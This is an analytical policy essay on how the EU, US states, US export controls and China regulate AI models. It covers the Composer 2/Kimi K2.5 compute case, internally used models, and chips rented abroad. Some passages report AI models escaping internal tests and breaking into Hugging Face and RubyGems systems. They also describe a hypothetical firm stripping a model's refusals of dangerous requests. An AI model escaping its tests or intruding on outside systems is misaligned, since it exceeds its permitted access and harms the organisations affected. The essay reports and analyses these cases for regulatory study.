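Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law modelled on the other two, but it also requires third-party safety audits. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the law as part of a push by states to build a national framework in the absence of federal rules. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it before it passed, according to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026). Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have proposed similar bills,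 which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* takes as a sign of an emerging consensus.

A 90-day training run on 20,000 chips can use about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is six times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, but New York's law wouldn't apply because its threshold is 10^26 FLOP. The developer would have to run the chips for about 145 days to reach that threshold.

Revenue is an even stranger measure of danger. New York's law covers a company with a very capable model and a successful chatbot, but not a well-funded laboratory that has trained the same model and sells nothing. The revenue requirement does spare small companies a burden, and most developers who can afford 10^26 operations also have large sales. Still, the line isn't settled even in California. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) includes which companies to cover among the choices the state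 faces as it puts its law into practice.

Under New York's wording, the developer need not be American. A large French or Chinese company whose model runs in a data centre in Manhattan would seem to meet the test, though collecting a penalty from it could be harder. Hacker and colleagues think only a handful of countries have the power to enforce digital rules abroad.

### China: the domestic public and the border

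China's Interim Measures of 2023 apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an API. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public.

Once a company offers such a service, its duties also cover how the model was trained, as in the EU. It must get its training data, and any model it builds on, from lawful sources. The Measures also allow the internet regulator to have technical measures taken against foreign services that break Chinese rules. In practice that means blocking them, so China doesn't have to collect fines abroad.

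A Chinese developer that serves only foreigners therefore has no duties under the Measures. New export rules may cover some of these developers. In October 2026 the commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies for export control, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

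China's Ministry of Commerce said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, exporters have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

Under the draft, a Chinese developer would not need a licence to run a restricted model in Beijing for a customer in Jakarta, but it would need one to install the same model in a Jakarta data centre. The draft would thus restrict the export of model weights but not foreign access to the service, whereas the American order against Anthropic stopped that access too.

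### Step by step

The table shows which steps of a model's chain each of these regimes covers. "Partial" means a regime covers only some of the people who take the step, or only some of what they do.

| Step | EU AI Act | US export controls | California, New York and Illinois | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Partial: duties start when the model reaches the EU market, then reach back | Partial: chips and some rented computing power, not the training itself | Partial: very large models only, and mainly large developers | Partial: only if the developer serves the mainland public |
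| Release of weights | Covered if commercial, with lighter duties for most open models | Empty: published software is generally outside | Partial: very large models only, and mainly large developers | Partial: simplified licensing under the draft export list |
| Modification | Partial: only a very large change makes the modifier the model's provider | Empty once the weights are public | Empty for small firms | Partial: only if the modifier serves the mainland public |
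| Hosting | Partial: whoever supplies the model under its own name, not a website that stores it | Partial: some rented computing power, and models that an order names | Partial: New York covers models operated there, but only from large developers | Partial: services to the mainland public; the draft export list omits remote access |
| Use | Partial: organisations in the EU and output that reaches it, not private use | Partial: controlled technical information that reaches foreigners | Empty | Partial: through duties on the service's provider |

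An empty cell isn't necessarily a gap, since another regime in the same row may cover the step. For example, US export controls don't cover published weights, but EU and state law cover the largest open models. Coverage is worse for modification, where a small firm that alters a public model and doesn't serve the Chinese public can have no duty concerning the alteration under any regime in the row.

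The table makes AI regulation look more widespread than it is, because it leaves out most countries. Many of them have no binding AI rules, so their columns would be empty. The table also leaves out ordinary law. Fraud and computer intrusion are crimes in most places whether or not the criminal uses AI, but police usually act after the harm is done, and they don't test models beforehand.

### One model, two routes

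Suppose a large company in California trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and posts the weights online. California's SB 53 applies to the company. The EU's AI Act also applies, because people in Germany can download the model. With this much training compute, even an open-source developer must appoint a representative in the EU and test the model for systemic risks. The company probably doesn't need an export licence.

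A small firm in Leeds downloads the model and spends a few thousand pounds fine-tuning it to stop refusing dangerous requests. This triggers no AI rules because the firm is too small for the American state laws, the change is too small to make the firm the model's provider in the EU, and the United Kingdom has no binding AI law.

The firm then sells subscriptions in Germany. This places an AI system on the EU market, which makes the firm its provider even though it is in Leeds. But the duties for an ordinary chatbot are mostly about transparency, such as telling users they are talking to a machine. They don't include testing whether the altered model will help someone attack a power station. The developer in California did test its model for such things, but the version it tested refused dangerous requests, unlike the one on sale.

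German officials have the most power if the subscriber is a German company, because it counts as a deployer and they can enforce the Act against it. If the subscriber is a private person using the service for a hobby, the Act places no duties on him, and the officials can pursue only the firm in Leeds, which may ignore their letters.

Even fewer rules apply if the original model comes from China. Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai with $200 million in revenue trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, offers no service in China and publishes the weights. The firm in Leeds alters the model as before and sells it to customers in New York. The Interim Measures don't apply, because nobody is offering a service to the public in mainland China. New York's law doesn't apply to the laboratory, which is below both thresholds, or to the firm in Leeds. US export controls don't apply either, because they don't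 cover imports.

That leaves the EU, where anyone can download the model and it is well above the systemic-risk threshold. Although the model goes from Shanghai to New York by way of Leeds, only an authority in Brussels could demand safety tests. If the laboratory adds a licence term that clearly excludes the EU, it may avoid that duty too. The model could then reach its American users with, at most, an export registration or a simplified licence in Beijing.

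## Who answers for a model after someone else has modified it

The firm in Leeds had no duties as a model provider because it had changed the model only slightly. A firm that changes a model a great deal can become responsible for it, at least in the EU. Under the AI Act, further training can produce a new model, but the Act doesn't settle who is then responsible or how large the change must be, as the law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The European Commission addressed both points in its July 2025 guidelines, with a test based mostly on the number of arithmetic operations used in the further training.

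### The one-third rule

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Since these are hard to measure, the Commission uses training compute as an indicator. A modifier normally becomes a provider if:

compute used for the modification > 1/3 × compute used to train the original

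Developers often keep their training compute secret. A modifier who doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it doesn't.

These fallback values are almost always stricter than the real threshold, because most models in each class took more than 10^25 or 10^23 FLOP to train. If the original took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a modifier that knows this can use almost 7 × 10^25 FLOP before it becomes a provider, compared with only 3.3 × 10^24 for one that doesn't. Modifiers therefore gain nothing from not knowing the original compute, and a developer that hides it limits how much firms can modify its model before they become providers.

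The threshold depends on the size of the original model because the compute needed to train on a given set of examples grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. A single fixed threshold would cover firms that make modest changes to huge models and miss firms that rebuild small ones.

The new provider must document only its own changes, apply a copyright policy only to the data it added, and publish a summary of that data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, so the new provider must also meet the extra duties for such models. The Commission's reasoning is that the original developer can't reasonably foresee what such a large modification will do.

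A developer that keeps training its own model remains responsible for it, because the Commission treats it as the same model throughout its life. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, it is less clear who has modified it. The Commission decides this case by case, and control of the weights may be an important factor.

### How the rule changed

The Commission's April 2025 draft was stricter. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), it would have made the modifier a provider if the modification used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, however large the original model was. If the original was below 10^25 FLOP and the modification took the combined total above that, the modifier would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk, with duties covering the whole model.

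The final version has no such rule, but it requires anyone who checks a model against the 10^25 threshold to include the compute used to produce any existing weights the model started from. The combined total therefore still matters once a modifier becomes a provider, though many modifiers never become one.

Suppose one developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another firm adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, but the addition is less than a quarter of the original compute. The draft would have made the second firm responsible for a systemic-risk model. Under the final version, the second firm normally isn't a provider, and the first developer's training compute was below the threshold.

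The European Commission has said it will review the guidelines as experience accumulates. In late August 2026 its website still listed the July 2025 version. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change for modified models among the July 2026 amendments to the Act.

### A Chinese model inside an American product

The Commission expected few modifications to pass the threshold at first. Eight months later, a well-known product had apparently passed it by a wide margin.

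Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 in early 2026. Anysphere, the American company behind the programming tool Cursor, used it as the starting point for Composer 2, a model that writes and edits software. Anysphere launched Composer 2 in March without mentioning Kimi.

A developer who goes by Fynn discovered the connection within hours, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Fynn routed Cursor's internet traffic through a program that displayed each request, and found a model name that included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor's previous model had blocked this kind of inspection, and Anysphere soon blocked it again, but the finding was already public. Fynn's post drew 2.6 million views.

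Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, confirmed the connection within hours, and the co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that the company should have mentioned Kimi from the start. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, and explained that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under "an authorized commercial partnership". VentureBeat suggested that Cursor might not have met the licence's requirement to credit Kimi at first, but neither VentureBeat nor Moonshot alleged a breach of the AI Act. Members of the US Congress later investigated Anysphere, Airbnb and DoorDash over their use of Chinese models.

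The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and describes how the company modified it. The team first trained the model further on a large dataset, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The copies of the model that made these attempts ran in data centres in the United States and Europe. Part of the second step of the chain therefore took place in Europe, where officials had no particular reason to notice it.

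### How much compute each company used

eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Robinson put the base model's share of the total compute at about a quarter, with the rest coming from Cursor's own training. Cursor's modification therefore used about three times as much compute as the original model. The one-third rule sets the threshold at a third of the original model's compute, so Cursor used about nine times the threshold amount. Robinson's estimate doesn't need to be accurate for this rule to apply, because a modification passes the threshold whenever the base accounts for less than three quarters of the total.

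Whether the model also passed the 10^25 line depends on absolute figures, which Robinson didn't give. The estimate here comes from neither company. It uses a common approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token (a word or part of a word), so 32 billion is the number to use in estimating its training compute. According to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on 15 trillion tokens, then turned it into K2.5 by training it on about 15 trillion more, plus 0.7 trillion in a later stage. The total training compute is therefore 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (30.7 × 10^12), or about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

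| Quantity | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 2.9 × 10^24 |
| Further training that produced Kimi K2.5 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.5 in total | 5.9 × 10^24 |
| Threshold for a modifier of Kimi K2.5 | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| Cursor's training, if the base was a quarter of the total | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Composer 2 in total | 2.4 × 10^25 |

On this estimate, Kimi K2.5 is below the systemic-risk threshold and Composer 2 is well above it. Cursor's training would exceed the threshold even without counting the compute used to train Kimi K2.5.

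The estimate could be too high or too low. It leaves out Moonshot's own reinforcement learning, which the token counts don't cover. For Kimi K2.5 to reach 10^25 FLOP by itself, the reinforcement learning would have needed about 70% as much compute as all the earlier training.

Cursor's share, on the other hand, may include compute that the Commission wouldn't count. In reinforcement learning, much of the compute goes to the model's attempts at tasks, not to adjusting its weights. For ordinary models, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to adjusting the weights, but when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, it counts nearly all compute that improved the model's capabilities, probably including the attempts. Even if only a quarter of Cursor's compute counted, the modification would still be more than twice the threshold and the total would be just above 10^25.

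Figures for the next version support the estimate. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same base, and Cursor's *Composer* attributes 85% of the model's compute to Cursor's own training. Build Fast with AI (2026) interprets Cursor's chart as splitting the rest evenly, with 7.5% each for Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5, which is consistent with two training rounds of about 15 trillion tokens each. On these figures, Cursor would have used almost six times as much compute as Moonshot.

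### Who would answer for Composer 2

If customers in the EU can use Composer 2, these figures would make Anysphere its provider, and the Act would presume that the model poses systemic risk. This holds even though Anysphere offers the model inside its own product, because the Commission treats a company's model as on the market once the company sells a product containing it.

Anysphere could argue that Composer 2 isn't a general-purpose model. The Commission excludes models that can do only a narrow range of tasks, such as transcribing speech, and the Cursor Research Team describes Composer 2 as specialised for software engineering. But it started as a general model, and programming is a broader skill than transcription. A provider can also argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, despite the compute, but this would be harder for Anysphere because it advertised "frontier-level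 coding intelligence".

None of this shows that Anysphere broke the law. It may have notified the Commission and met all its duties. When Anysphere launched Composer 2, the Commission couldn't yet fine model providers. It can now fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

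Even if everyone complied, no single company would have to explain the whole model to the AI Office. Anysphere would have to test all of Composer 2, including whatever it inherited from Kimi, but would have to document only its own training. The exemptions for open-source models might mean that Moonshot doesn't have to give officials any documentation of the base model, which accounts for about a quarter of the compute. The AI Office would then depend on what Moonshot chose to publish about the base and on its compulsory summary of the training data.

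### Small changes with large effects

Suppose the firm in Leeds fine-tunes Kimi K2.5 to stop refusing dangerous requests, using 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each. By the same formula, this takes about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly a millionth of the threshold. Cursor used about nine million times as much compute and mainly made the model better at programming.

In principle, the Leeds firm could still become the model's provider. The one-third rule is only an indicator, and the underlying test is whether the firm significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing the refusals from a very capable model arguably meets that test.

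In practice, companies that modify a model seem unlikely to become its provider. The European Commission says in its published answers to common questions that this happens only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass the one-third threshold. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, gives the example of a company that puts a lightly fine-tuned model in a chatbot. The company has no duties as a model provider if its changes are far below the threshold and don't materially alter the model's capabilities or systemic risk. This leaves open what happens when a change below the threshold does alter the risk.

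Before releasing a model, the original developer may have to consider how others might modify it. A provider of a systemic-risk model must assess its risks throughout the model's life, and the Commission excuses the provider only from foreseeing the effects of *large* modifications. A provider can easily foresee that somebody will remove an open model's refusals. A careful developer would therefore test what its model can do without them, and might decide not to publish the weights.

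But that duty applies only to models with systemic risk. If Kimi K2.5 is below the threshold, as the estimate suggests, the AI Act didn't require Moonshot to test for such misuse, and it doesn't require the Leeds firm to do so either.

### Is compute a good test of responsibility?

Compute has practical advantages as a test. A company knows roughly how much it will use before it starts, since it has to rent or buy the chips, and the Commission accepts estimates within a margin of 30%. A small firm can usually tell that it is far below the threshold. Without a simple rule, thousands of businesses that fine-tune models might need legal advice about whether they had created a new model.

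The obvious alternative is to compare what the model can do before and after the change, but the results depend heavily on the test. On Cursor's own set of programming tasks, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3, an improvement of about 25 points. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test, Composer 2 scored 73.7. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 when the Cursor team tested it and 73.0 according to Moonshot, so the improvement was either almost nine points or less than one. A company that wanted to avoid becoming a provider could choose the comparison that showed the smallest improvement.

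Compute is a poor guide to danger, though, and a rule based on it can place responsibility on the wrong party. If a university takes a small model trained with 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP and uses another 6 × 10^22 to teach it Icelandic, it has used 40% of the original's compute and normally becomes a provider, while the firm in Leeds doesn't.

The relative threshold also allows more compute for modifications as models grow. By the estimate above, a firm modifying a 2 × 10^26 FLOP model could use nearly four times as much compute as Cursor did without becoming a provider. Firms can also modify a model one after another. If three firms in turn each added 30% of Kimi K2.5's original compute, the final model would pass 10^25 FLOP, but no firm would pass the one-third threshold.

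A firm that trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice called distillation, doesn't have to count the compute used to train the stronger model.

Officials also depend on companies for the figures. The public knows that Cursor did most of the training only because an executive said so after Fynn found the model's name. The AI Office can demand such figures from a provider, but it first has to suspect that the company is a provider.

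EU legislators used a different test for AI systems. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that someone who modifies a system so that it becomes high-risk may become its provider. This test depends on the new use, not on how much work the change took. A firm that spent an afternoon turning a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants could become a provider. CERRE acknowledges that the purpose and risk class of general-purpose systems can be hard to determine. This is even harder for models, because the firm in Leeds can truthfully say that its model has no particular purpose.

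Compute works reasonably well for deciding who should document a model, since a firm that has done a lot of training has a lot to document, but badly for deciding who should check whether a change has made the model dangerous. A rule that also covered anyone who deliberately removes safeguards from a capable model would catch the Leeds firm without burdening the university. It would be harder to enforce, because removing safeguards doesn't result in a large bill for computing power.

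### What open-source developers don't have to do

Legislators exempted qualifying open-source models from most of the paperwork because they reasoned that published models help research and the economy, and that anyone can examine them. The copyright policy and training summary are still required because published weights reveal little about the training data.

To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The developer can require users to credit it and can impose proportionate restrictions for safety. It can't limit the model to research or demand a separate licence from companies with more than a certain number of users.

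The developer also can't charge for the model. The Commission interprets this broadly, so a model doesn't qualify if people can use it only through the developer's own website and that site carries paid advertising. The developer can still sell optional support or a premium version.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) page lists the licence as a modified MIT licence. The MIT licence is a short, permissive standard text. Whether Kimi K2.5 qualifies for the exemptions depends on the modifications. A requirement to credit Kimi would not disqualify it, but a cap on commercial users would.

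The exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk, even if the developer publishes everything and charges nothing. The Commission applies this limit to each model separately, so Moonshot wouldn't lose an exemption for Kimi K2.5 just because Cursor turned it into a larger model.

A developer could take advantage of this by stopping training just below 10^25 FLOP, publishing the weights and leaving others to continue the training. That would be regulatory arbitrage if the developer did it to avoid the duties, but nothing suggests that Moonshot planned its training this way.

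### Recalling a model

The Commission can order a provider to reduce a model's risks or recall it from the market. Such an order could work quickly for a closed model. For example, Anysphere could stop offering Composer 2, and its customers would have no copy to keep using.

Moonshot could delete its Kimi K2.5 page, but downloaded copies would remain, and at least one other user has already posted a duplicate on Hugging Face. A recall of Kimi K2.5 would not automatically affect Composer 2 either. Anysphere controls that model's weights, which are a modified version of Kimi's.

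A safety fix to a base model doesn't automatically reach the models built on it. If Moonshot found a serious flaw in Kimi K2.5 and published a corrected version, Anysphere couldn't simply swap it in. It would have to repeat its own training, which made up about three quarters of the total compute, on the new base or find a way to correct the flaw in its own model. Smaller firms that had fine-tuned Kimi could switch with less compute, but Moonshot may not know who they are.

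A developer can't retrieve a model file once it has published it, so it would be unfair to hold the developer responsible for every later use. But the developer does choose whether to publish the file, and until then it controls every copy. The AI Act requires it to assess the dangers of misuse before publishing only if the model already poses systemic risk.

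## Models used only inside the company that built them

A developer can benefit from a model without releasing it, because its staff can use the model to write software, look for security holes and, above all, build the next model. Most AI rules apply when a company releases a model, sells it or offers it as a service, so they may not apply to a model used only internally, however capable it is.

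Many leading models are used only inside the company that built them for some time. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, according to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025, updated May 2026), a legal commentary. The evaluation group METR estimated in early 2026 that developers' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of the tasks models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a two-month lead means a company's staff can give its models tasks about 1.5 times as long as its customers can.

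That lead is modest, but it is an average, and a company can keep a particular model to itself indefinitely. The lead could also grow if internal models speed up AI research. Google DeepMind has used AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, to make training those models more efficient. OpenAI aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and said that month that it had done so.

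Suppose a company finishes a new model every three months, uses each one to help build the next, and sells only the fourth. A regulator whose rules apply only when a model is sold would see none of these models until the fourth, nine months after the company finished the first.

### What the AI Act says about a company's own use

The EU's AI Act covers a company's own use of an AI system more clearly than its own use of a model. Under the Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union" (SpringLex, 2024, an unofficial copy of the Act). The Act has no matching rule for general-purpose models. A model's provider has duties only once it has placed the model on the EU market, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then.

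This seems to exclude internal models, but Recital 97 complicates matters. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the passage, which makes four points that are hard to fit together:

- If a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
- The duties don't apply to a developer's own model in purely internal processes, if these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.
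- Models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties.
- The definition shouldn't cover models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market.

As Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* points out, the European Commission's guidelines count internal use as placing a model on the market if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that screens a chatbot's answers to European customers would seem to meet that test, even if no customer deals with it directly. A model that summarises staff meetings probably wouldn't. It could still be covered if it poses systemic risk, depending on whether the Act's statement that such models should "always" be subject to its obligations overrides the exemption.

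A model that only writes code for training its successor is a harder case. The company would call this use research, but a regulator could reply that the company needs the model to make its next product.

### The argument over unreleased models

In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. She considers this especially important for AI systems that could create new versions of themselves without human help, since companies would often run such systems internally.

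Pistillo sets out a detailed argument for the same conclusion:

1. A model can't do much research by itself. It needs software tools, computing power and access to the company's code, and once it has them it is part of a system.
2. A company that starts using this system in the EU puts it into service.
3. Under Recital 97, the model inside the system then counts as placed on the market.
4. The company therefore has a model provider's duties.

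Pistillo adds that, under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover in-house systems built on narrow models but not those built on the most capable general-purpose models.

The second step is weakest when applied to an American developer. If the model runs in Virginia and only staff in San Francisco use it, the company hasn't put anything into service in the EU, though it arguably has once engineers in its Dublin office use the model every day. The company might then avoid the duties by closing the Dublin engineers' accounts, which costs far less than moving a headquarters. The third step can also be challenged, because it relies on a recital and not an article.

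Pistillo uses EU chemicals law to interpret the Act's exemption for scientific research. That law distinguishes scientific research, done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, from research aimed at a product, which can run at full production scale. By analogy, training a model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would count as scientific research, but using the company's best model to improve the next product would not. The analogy is sensible, but the AI Act doesn't define either kind of research. Product research also has its own exemption, which lasts until the company places the model on the market or puts the system into service, so the argument again depends on the second step.

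Other lawyers read the Act more narrowly. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, says the Act's definitions of a model, a provider and placing on the market, read together, leave room to argue that the duties don't apply before release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that the Act is product legislation and that experts disagree about what the AI Office can do while a developer is still testing a model.

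The Commission told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. This answer fits the text best when the company also sells some version of the model. The Commission treats a model that its developer keeps training as one model, so an internal version could come under the duties that apply to the public version. This reasoning applies much less to a model that shares no training run with anything on the market. If only staff outside the EU use such a model, the narrow reading is more natural. Pistillo's reading is stronger when European staff use the model as an everyday tool.

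### What three American states require

The frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois apply to developers based on the models they train, so the laws can cover a company that hasn't released a model. They put no duties on a model's customers, but they address the developer's own use of the model.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage the risk of catastrophe from internal use of their frontier models, and to explain how they do this in their published safety frameworks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Huxiu notes that retraining counts towards the law's compute threshold and that Illinois names development as a trigger, but that the main disclosure duties still start with deployment.

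| Provision | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the law apply before release? | Yes, once training starts on a large enough model | Yes, if someone develops or operates the model partly in the state | Yes, development is a trigger |
| Must the developer manage risks from internal use? | Yes, expressly | Probably, since legislators harmonised the law with California's | Probably, since the law follows California's model |
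| When must it publish details of a new model? | At deployment | Probably at deployment | At deployment |
| Must an outside auditor check the developer's work? | No | No | Yes, every year |

In California, the developer decides what to test and writes the summary. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. It adds that California still needs a response to AI that fully automates AI research.

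SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrow. As enacted, it covers a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers a few other events, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. A developer whose internal model damages another company's computers may therefore have nothing to report. Illinois's annual audit lets an outsider check on a developer regularly, though the developer could build several models between audits.

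### The Hugging Face case

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an internal test and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI is American, and Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* describes Hugging Face as American too. However, Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident also affected customers in the EU. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) identifies one of the models as Sol, OpenAI's flagship. OpenAI's technical report, which Andrš quotes, found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident".

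The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it told law enforcement about the intrusion and then disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI came forward five days later. Until then, the police apparently had no suspect, and an official supervising OpenAI could have read about the attack without connecting it to the company.

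Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations' systems, had each informed the Commission before going public. Stan reports that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, complained that he and his colleagues had learned of OpenAI's incident from a corporate blog. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI could have informed the Commission without informing Parliament.

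At the time, the Commission could ask questions but couldn't yet fine anyone for not answering. In August, it sent formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, asking about security, independent testing and the monitoring of models in use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), says that OpenAI and Anthropic received theirs after the AI Office found that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

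Whether the Commission can go further depends on the disputed question of whether the Act covers internal models. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that it won't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, objected that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that escaping from a test is hardly the same as being put into service. The Act's wording better supports Scannell, because a company places a model on the market by supplying it, and an escape isn't a supply. The Commission's position makes more sense as a claim about the Act's purpose, since the same people are harmed whether the model was supplied or escaped.

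*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Much could depend on which models take part. The Commission can rely on the duties that apply to models sold in the EU if one of those is involved, but if an internal research model acts alone, the Commission first has to show that the Act covers internal use.

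The Commission's strongest remedies also suit products better than internal models. It can restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled, but these measures don't affect a model that was never available there. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and is using another. Pandit suggested that regulators could instead require restrictions on a model's internet access until the developer has dealt with the safety problems.

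In the United States, older laws let people act without first settling what counts as a release. Bot Mutiny reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that a legal nonprofit sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. These actions all came after the break-in, and none of them would have let an official examine the research model in June.

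### One legislature could close the gap

The companies on both sides of the case were American, so OpenAI didn't need to exploit a difference between countries' rules to keep its research model out of sight. In the earlier example of the firm in Leeds, the developer, the modifier and the customers were in three places, and no single government could supervise all of them. In this case, California or the US Congress could require by law that powerful models be inspected before their developers start using them, and that law would cover OpenAI whether or not any other country agreed.

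Each regime is weak on models used only internally, for a different reason. The EU's duties for models depend on a model being placed on the market, California relies on the developer's own assessment, the US federal scheme is voluntary, and China's Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public. The June 2026 export order did cover Anthropic's own foreign employees, but it controlled who used the models, not what they used them for.

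Officials also have to find out what is happening, so better wording wouldn't be enough. In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, an outside software service. According to Soares, the Commission later acknowledged that the AI Act required OpenAI to submit a report and that OpenAI had failed to do so.

Models can therefore become more capable unobserved, without any arbitrage. Under the earlier condition for when moving is worthwhile, keeping a model in-house has no relocation cost and little expected penalty, and the company loses only the sales from that model. That loss may be small if last year's model still sells well. Holding back a model to avoid the duties, while using it to improve the products on sale, could count as categorical arbitrage, since the company exploits a legal label rather than a border. But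 companies also hold models back to finish testing them, to hide them from competitors or because they cost too much to run, and an outsider would rarely know which reason mattered.

Arbitrage between countries would become more attractive if one government did regulate internal use strictly. An internal model is easier to move than a product because it has no customers to keep. The company needs only a data centre in another country, and its researchers can log in remotely. A law that covered only models on servers inside the country would therefore be easy to avoid. If the law also covered models used by researchers working there, the company would have to move its staff to avoid it, which most developers would find much harder.

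## Computing power rented abroad and abilities copied from foreign models

Chinese developers can train models by logging in to data centres in other countries. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced American chips to them, but until November 2026 its export rules mostly left them free to rent the same chips abroad. They can also distil American models by training their own models on the American models' answers. Either way, a developer gains abilities that the US government wants to keep from it, without any restricted chip or file entering China.

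### Renting chips in a third country

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates this requirement. A Chinese developer's Singapore branch would therefore need a licence to buy Nvidia's best chips.

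A Malaysian company could buy the chips, though, and rent them to the same developer. This was possible because the export rules covered shipments, and the chips had gone to Malaysia and stayed there. The bureau advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power through the cloud wasn't subject to the rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The May 2026 guidance didn't end such rentals. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) says that genuine data centre operators that followed the export rules could keep using the chips they held.

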